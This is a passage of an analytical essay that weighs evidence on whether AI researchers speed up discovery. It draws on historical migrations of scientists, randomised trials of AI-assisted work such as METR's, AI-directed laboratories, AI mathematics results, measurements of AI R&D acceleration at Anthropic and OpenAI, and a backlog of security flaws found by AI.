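Many of the scientists Germany dismissed went on working elsewhere. By 1944, about 2,400 Jewish academics had fled to the United States, according to the Joint Data Center's review *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied how the chemists among them affected American invention. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they discover, whereas the government kept a lot of physics secret, as Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014).

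Moser and colleagues compared patents by American inventors between 1920 and 1970 in the émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of German chemists who did not come to America. After 1933, patents in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 per cent relative to the others. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already booming in America, the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when the chemists had no reason to plan for an American career. The researchers again found a large increase.

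Records of more than 500,000 inventors show that the émigrés increased patenting by drawing new people into these fields, not by making the chemists already there more productive. Patenting stayed high into the 1950s. The total gain is hard to judge because some of the newcomers would otherwise have invented something else. Suppose two fields produce 100 patents each, and inventors responsible for 13 of them move from one field to the other. The second field then produces about 30 per cent more patents than the first, although the total hasn't changed. The gain to American invention probably lies between nothing and the full 31 per cent gain in those fields.

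When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had been very strong in some branches and much less active in others, so Borjas and Doran, who carried out the study, could compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities with Americans whose work did not.

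Americans in the overlapping branches published less after 1992. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total mathematical output grew much. Universities had few new posts and journals had limited space, so a gifted newcomer often took a place that an American would have had.

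Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so this is the clearest evidence that institutions can limit research when talent is plentiful, though it may exaggerate the effect. Borjas and Doran counted papers and citations, but places in leading journals are valued partly because they are scarce, and their number would not have grown even if the Soviets had brought much better mathematics. They also could not measure how much mathematicians elsewhere gained from Soviet methods that had previously been hard to learn.

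The two cases suggest that extra researchers add most where other people can join them. In chemistry, new inventors could enter the émigrés' fields, so the émigrés could have an effect without anyone having to leave. In mathematics, the number of salaried posts hardly changed. AI systems that do research need no salary or permanent post, so this limit would not apply to them, but human mathematicians would still have to find time to read their work.

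### From a few more researchers to millions

All of these changes were much smaller than those Altman expects, so they are a poor guide to abundance. The table shows what happens to output when only the number of researchers changes, assuming that researchers account for two-thirds of the cost of research.

| Change in the number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer | −6.9% | −6.8% | −6.7% |
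| 10% more | +6.5% | +6.6% | +6.7% |
| 1,000 times as many | 3 times | 100 times | 667 times |

No historian could measure the differences in the table's first two rows, even with perfect records. Waldinger's figures are good evidence that scientists mattered in 1933, but they are compatible with every column.

The people in these studies also added knowledge as well as labor. The émigré chemists knew things that few Americans knew, which is probably why others followed them into their fields. A million copies of one AI system have all learned from the same material. If they also tend to try the same approaches, they would duplicate one another's work more than a million people would, which corresponds to a low λ in the idea production function. Developers might avoid this duplication by training different systems or assigning them different problems.

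Thousands of machine researchers might also make it worthwhile to reorganise a whole field around them, with automated laboratories and new ways of checking results. No group of immigrants had this advantage, and the arrival of 300 mathematicians did not change how anyone did mathematics. There is no historical example of such a large and sudden increase in the number of researchers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

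## Controlled experiments on AI assistance in research

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI assistance, but on a much smaller scale than millions of AI researchers joining a field overnight, which nobody can test experimentally. In the best-known trial, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied software developers between February and June 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These were large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

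change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. The scientists Altman describes, who feel two or three times more productive, could be overestimating the benefit in the same way.

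Earlier experiments had found time savings of up to 56 per cent, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. Other studies counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment. They warned that the slowdown might not occur in other settings or with later AI.

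### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Later AI seems to have helped more. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers (uncertainty range: 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

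METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers kept tasks suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

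The resulting error can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three of them take an hour each and the other seven still take ten, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial shows no saving.

The first trial partly shared this weakness. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and says it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. For the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The correction raises the overall speed-up from 6 per cent to about 20 per cent, using values the author chose to favour large effects.

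METR has considered paying more for shorter trials, setting the tasks itself, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. It has also used surveys, and in May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Fast work is worth less if someone has to redo it, and according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

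In retrospect, the survey's respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR more recently used company data, not an experiment, to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

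### AI on research problems

METR has also compared people with AI working alone on a research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people 16 hours and costs about $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt on improving the record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, whereas people would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money. AI achieved more than people only on budgets of up to $3,300 at most, though newer models may do better.

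Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article, find errors in its code, and test whether its conclusions held under other assumptions. Teams without AI reproduced 94 per cent of the results and teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced 91 per cent. Teams in which ChatGPT led the work with little human oversight reproduced 37 per cent and took longer.

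People working without AI succeeded 94 per cent of the time, so AI had almost no room to improve on that measure. It had more room to help in the search for errors, but the teams without AI found significantly more of the major ones. The trial's main weakness is that Brodeur and colleagues held the events between February and November 2024, so the paper was out of date as a guide to current AI before it appeared.

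In a much larger trial, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took about 31,000 papers that scientists had posted online in early 2024 and emailed the authors AI-written comments on half of them. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions than the others. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this came to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest among less established researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. Many recipients may never have opened the email, in which case the effect of reading the comments would be larger. But the other group received no email, so a simple reminder might have prompted some of the revisions. Wang and colleagues also did not measure whether the papers became more useful.

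The trial most relevant to Kelly's argument about thinking and observation tested research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 43 experts in natural language processing one idea each to carry out. An AI had produced 24 of the ideas, and other experts had produced 19. Each project took about 100 hours, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results. In earlier reviews of the written proposals, the AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). After testing, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78.

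The final difference was too small to show that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores, so expert reviewers could not tell from the proposals which ideas would work. That makes testing the limiting step when ideas are plentiful. The AI system in this study generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic before removing duplicates and ranking the rest. Testing all 4,000 at 100 hours each would take one person 200 working years.

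### Laboratories directed by AI

Robots can do some of the testing. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that people can check an AI's mathematical proposals at almost no cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Several groups have therefore connected AI models to automated laboratories. The model proposes tests, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to plan the next round.

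OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used this approach to make proteins more cheaply. Their method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses extract from broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures, and robots prepared them in plates of 384 tiny wells. Over six rounds and six months, they tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cost of a test protein fell from a previous record of $698 a gram to $422, and each litre yielded 27 per cent more protein.

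GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the record came in the last three rounds, which took two months. Just before those rounds, staff had improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the previous cost, and the standard protocol used a fixed amount of each per reaction, less than the previous record holders had used. By a rough calculation, using less accounts for between two-fifths and half of the saving, although GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with the smaller amounts.

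Smith and colleagues compared their result with another laboratory's published record, not with mixtures chosen by people or an ordinary statistical program for the same robots over the same six months. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of GPT-5 from the benefit of testing 36,000 mixtures. One of the best mixtures also worked less well for other proteins, and a standard test detected only six of the twelve they tried.

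Physical work and preparation seem to have taken most of the time. The last three rounds took about 20 days each, but a reaction usually needed only 20 hours to incubate, and GPT-5 probably spent a small part of the rest designing the plates. Staff had to prepare the extract, buy ingredients, load the robots, and replace solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. A faster model would have saved little time, but a better one might have needed fewer rounds.

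Chemists at the University of Liverpool made the comparison that the Ginkgo experiment lacked. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on two benchmark problems, one based on an experiment that uses light to produce hydrogen. Language models combined with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses each test from the results so far, did better than the statistical method alone. The same group then turned to a real catalysis experiment and concluded that language models do not replace chemists in it (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*).

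AI can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, even with robots. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five amino acids to test, and people still did some of the physical work. Interia's *Cyfrowi chemicy z intuicją. Agenci AI drastycznie skracają odkrywanie leków* reports that Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist listed existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Researchers picked five, and three worked against cells in the laboratory. Nobody can tell how much AI added without knowing how many would have worked if experts had chosen the drugs unaided.

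Faster testing can also produce mistakes more quickly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, published a correction in January 2026 that revised its claims about which materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked.

### Projects in which thinking takes no time

Suppose a research project takes ten months, four of them spent thinking and six in the laboratory. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project takes six months, so it runs 10 / 6 = 1.67 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from speeding up the laboratory work, as in Benjamin Jones's model.

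| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes half as long | 8 months | 1.25 times |
| Thinking is instantaneous | 6 months | 1.67 times |
| The same, and better planning removes a third of the laboratory work | 4 months | 2.5 times |
| Thinking is instantaneous, and robots halve the time for laboratory work | 3 months | 3.3 times |

A whole field could gain more or less than a single project. Scientists who no longer spend four months thinking could start other projects, so a field with plenty of spare laboratory space might finish well over 1.67 times as many projects a year. If its laboratories were already full, it would finish no more than before, unless AI also reduced the laboratory work each project needed.

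### The disowned materials study

In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research in a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Toner-Rodgers had posted it in November 2024, while a doctoral student at MIT. It was about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he reported that teams with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, also said that people should not rely on its findings.

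Neither optimists nor sceptics can therefore use these figures as evidence about whether AI speeds up discovery, though the drop from 44 per cent more materials to 17 per cent more products looks like an example of a weak link. MIT's decision leaves the size of AI's benefit to materials research unknown, but doesn't show that AI is useless there.

### From single tasks to whole fields

Even a sound trial can mislead about AI's effect on a whole field, because only some researchers in the trial get AI. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, and half of the researchers who submit papers get AI. They might publish 60 of the papers and the others 40, so AI would appear to raise output by half. But if everyone had AI, the journal would still publish 100 papers. Trials can also understate the gain from AI. When researchers with AI discover something that everyone can use, those without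 it benefit too, which narrows the difference between the groups.

Short trials also end before anyone knows which results mattered. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes 12 researchers who worked with AI for 100 minutes, with no comparison group. It recommends longer studies across several organisations, with independent judges of quality and some teams working without AI. Such studies would also give people time to learn the tools and reorganise their work, but the AI might be obsolete by the time the results came out.

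If a funder gave AI to some fields of science and withheld it from others for ten years, the comparison would be unreliable, because fields borrow one another's methods and there are too few of them for random assignment to even out their differences.

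## Observed results: research fields where AI already does much of the thinking

Nobody can assign AI to whole fields at random, but we can compare fields that differ in how much of their work is thought alone. In Benjamin Jones's model, abundant thinking speeds up a field most when its work needs little else. If the model is right, mathematics should gain the most. AI research should gain less because it also needs computing power. Software security should also gain less, because someone has to repair the flaws that AI finds. Biology should gain the least because it depends heavily on experiments.

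### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing each. If every problem took three hours, a single system would need about 16 months to work through them all, but enough computers working in parallel could finish in about three hours.

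International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Another result was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the hypothesis itself.

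OpenAI's model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. Companies seldom report how many attempts failed, which is needed to calculate such a rate. In August OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. At October's rate of about 9 per cent, there would be almost ten failures for every success. If failures cost as much as successes, each result would cost about 11 times as much as the successful attempt alone.

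The 9 per cent figure has its own problems, because OpenAI chose the questions, counted partial progress, and published only the results it judged significant enough. First Proof, a test set by outsiders, avoids most of them. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI first claimed six solutions, but the model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. This older model thus had a much higher success rate, but the mathematicians had already solved these problems and knew that each had an answer within reach. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 or so questions OpenAI chose have one.

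On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. The refutation is an algorithm that takes 2 to some power steps, where the power grows more slowly than n. Anthropic announced its own refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. Because two companies' systems solved the problem within weeks of each other, one lucky run can't explain the result.

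The discovery immediately changed theory, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Its practical value is less clear. If the exponent were n / log₂ n, a puzzle with 1,000 switches would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still far too many for any computer.

None of these results needed a new observation of the world, so Kelly's objection to "thinkism" doesn't apply to them, but they do need checking. If a careful reading took a specialist 40 hours, the 722 manuscripts would take one person about 14 working years. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, removes most of that delay. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found in November 2026 that about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. People still have to read the rest carefully.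 Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error.

A proof checked in Lean can be correct without anyone understanding it. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. For 3-SAT, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Understanding may therefore limit progress less than the length of the original proofs suggests, at least for results famous enough to attract attention. But someone has to decide which of the hundreds of lesser results are worth reading. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's successes an existence proof that it can make highly significant contributions, but adds that results vary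 a lot in importance.

### How much of AI research AI can do

AI researchers also work almost entirely at computers, but their work is much more varied than proving theorems. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The table adds figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the categories overlap.

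| Kind of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating results | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Writing code to serve models is almost entirely thinking, yet agents are worst at it. The code has to run quickly and reliably inside a large existing system, which may be harder to check than a proof. The share of thinking in a task is therefore a poor guide to how much AI can help with it today.

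A project also needs several of these steps. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, an agent that has to launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results will complete all three unaided only 16 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). People can rescue the project when the agent fails, but only if someone is available and notices the failure.

OpenAI warned that the rise since March may partly reflect which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of the tasks that suit them and 10 per cent of the others. If researchers learn to choose better, and the share of suitable tasks rises from a quarter to three-quarters, the overall success rate rises from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent without any improvement in the agents. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI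 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks over the year, which would hide some of the improvement.

Another difficulty is that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks whose outcomes nobody could classify, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows a 50 per cent success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report also needed human intervention. Epoch AI later tried six models, including the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its list of recent work.

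People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers who worked on its *pretraining* (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) credited every central idea to a person. Some of them developed ideas for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said their idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Infobae also quotes a researcher who has no confidence that people will keep their advantage in ideas for long.

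*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may overstate or understate AI's contribution.

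The 26 per cent figure is a weak guide to how much faster research gets. Suppose a project takes 100 working hours, and the tasks Claude leads no longer take people any time. If nothing else changes, 74 hours remain and the project runs 1.35 times as fast. If the 64 hours of work that Claude only assists with also take half as long, 42 hours remain and the project runs 2.4 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on how much time AI saves in the work it doesn't lead, which the index doesn't measure.

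### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the overall effect. It estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers.

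METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes can produce a change of this size. For example, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents did very little AI research. Around that time, developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

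Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it takes no payment for such work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration of its AI development at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress, especially shortly before selling shares to the public, but a company that has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up its research also has some reason to find that this hasn't happened yet.

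Company records are still the only source for what happens inside these laboratories. They are most useful for tracking counts made the same way over time, and much weaker as evidence of productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model let them work 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies researchers became at least twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

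### Whether researchers can replace computing power

If AI keeps making AI researchers faster, they could run short of computers to test their ideas on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that many took far fewer.

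The same article gives figures from Kaplan for two OpenAI models with almost identical pretraining results. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index, and the later o3 scored 149. Most of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. GPT-4.5 did better than either model in pretraining but scored only 137. More computing in pretraining therefore did not make up for the lack of a better method, though reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing.

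Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Computing can be that important even when the final training run is small, because developers use many other runs to find out what works. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI researcher Josh You says that the companies spend a lot of their computing on such experiments.

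Small experiments can also understate how much an algorithm helps at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to it from the older design helped as much as using six times more computing. The equivalent figure was 28 times at 10¹⁷ operations and an estimated 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 models. If the supply of computers had stopped growing earlier, the transformer would have brought a much smaller gain. Past improvements in algorithms may therefore overstate what a million AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers, and the estimates of r in the growth models rely on those improvements.

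Direct estimates of how easily researchers and computing can replace each other lead to opposite conclusions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate this elasticity of substitution. One version of their model gives 2.58, so researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing. A second version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gives about zero, which means almost no substitution is possible.

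Another approach is to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress with the same computers. Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain and suggested that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. It understands a model by the AI Futures Project to imply about eightfold.

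The future speedup these estimates imply depends on σ. If σ = 1, progress speeds up by a factor of N^w, where N is how many times faster researchers work and w is their weight in research. Each estimate then gives a value for w, and the speedup has no ceiling. If σ = 0.5, each estimate instead gives a ceiling on the speedup.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | w, if σ = 1 | Ceiling on progress, if σ = 0.5 |
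|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 0.33 | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 2.1 times |

METR's findings provide a rough test. If progress has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. With σ = 1, Anthropic's estimate would require its researchers to have become 23 times as fast, almost double what even the staff polls suggest. With σ = 0.5 it requires only 7.5 times, which is possible, but then progress is already close to its ceiling. The same observations fit a company that will soon run into a shortage of computing and one that won't. (At the low end of METR's range, they fit all of the estimates.)

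Researchers' preferences suggest that computing matters more than colleagues. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30 per cent of their team's computing and 40 per cent of its people. If both losses would hurt equally, 1 per cent of the computing is worth about 1.4 times as much as 1 per cent of the staff. With σ = 1, that makes w about 0.41, close to Redwood's guess. But the questions were hypothetical and covered only three months, and a team can postpone large experiments more easily for three months than for three years.

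There is little sign so far of a shortage of computing for experiments. METR found no evidence that such a shortage, or anything else it examined, would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but they had both more computing and better agents, so it is unclear which made the difference. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects computing could become a tighter limit as AI removes others.

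### Security flaws that wait for repair

In software security, AI can find flaws much faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total.

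That share will probably rise, since many of the reports are recent and repairs take time. Whether repairs can keep up with reports matters more. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair ten flaws a month, and AI raises the number of reports from eight a month to 80. Repairs would rise only from eight to ten a month, and the backlog would grow by 70 a month. Finding flaws twice as fast would then make the software no safer, and could make it less safe if attackers found the same flaws.

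More staff or better tools can relieve this limit. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. It controls its own code and can pay people to test and distribute repairs, whereas Anthropic has to persuade thousands of outsiders. AI can also write many of the repairs, though a maintainer still has to check that they break nothing else. Most flaws may not need urgent attention. In November, Clubic reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady while the total has more than doubled. Maintainers could use their limited time better if AI helped them identify those flaws in advance.

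### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to ten years of work for one person. Because biologists had already collected the DNA sequences, the agents didn't have to wait for any experiments.

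In early October nobody yet knew what the system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests possibilities, but biologists have to make the enzymes and test them on living cells or DNA to find out which is right. Biologists waited 20 years for such an experiment on CRISPR. The wait should be much shorter this time because they have better tools and know what to look for, but the agents' 21 hours of searching included none of this lab work. Even if the system turns out to do something useful for medicine, any treatment based on it would still have to go through clinical trials.

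The four fields fit Jones's prediction fairly well. Mathematicians had finished proofs within hours or days, while the biologists had only a promising lead. But ease of checking could explain the pattern equally well, since Lean can check a proof quickly and an experiment on an unknown enzyme may take months. The low success rate for code that serves models suggests that checking matters separately from the amount of thinking. If so, AI could speed up some physical sciences considerably once researchers have faster tests, even though they would still need laboratories.

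Scientists also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

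If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising question, though it still shows how fast agents can search once someone has chosen one. If the two groups found the system independently, AI reached a discovery that people had already made but not published. Measuring the time saved would require knowing how long the Copenhagen team's search took and how much Claude had helped them.

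## Case studies of delay: power supply, medical trials and factory electrification

Biologists still have to find out what the new enzymes do before anyone can use them. In other cases, people already know how to do something but still need years to do it. These delays show what progress needs besides ideas, such as materials, money, official approval or the consent of people nearby. Electricity for AI is an especially useful case because the companies waiting for it are among the richest in the world.

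### Electricity for data centres

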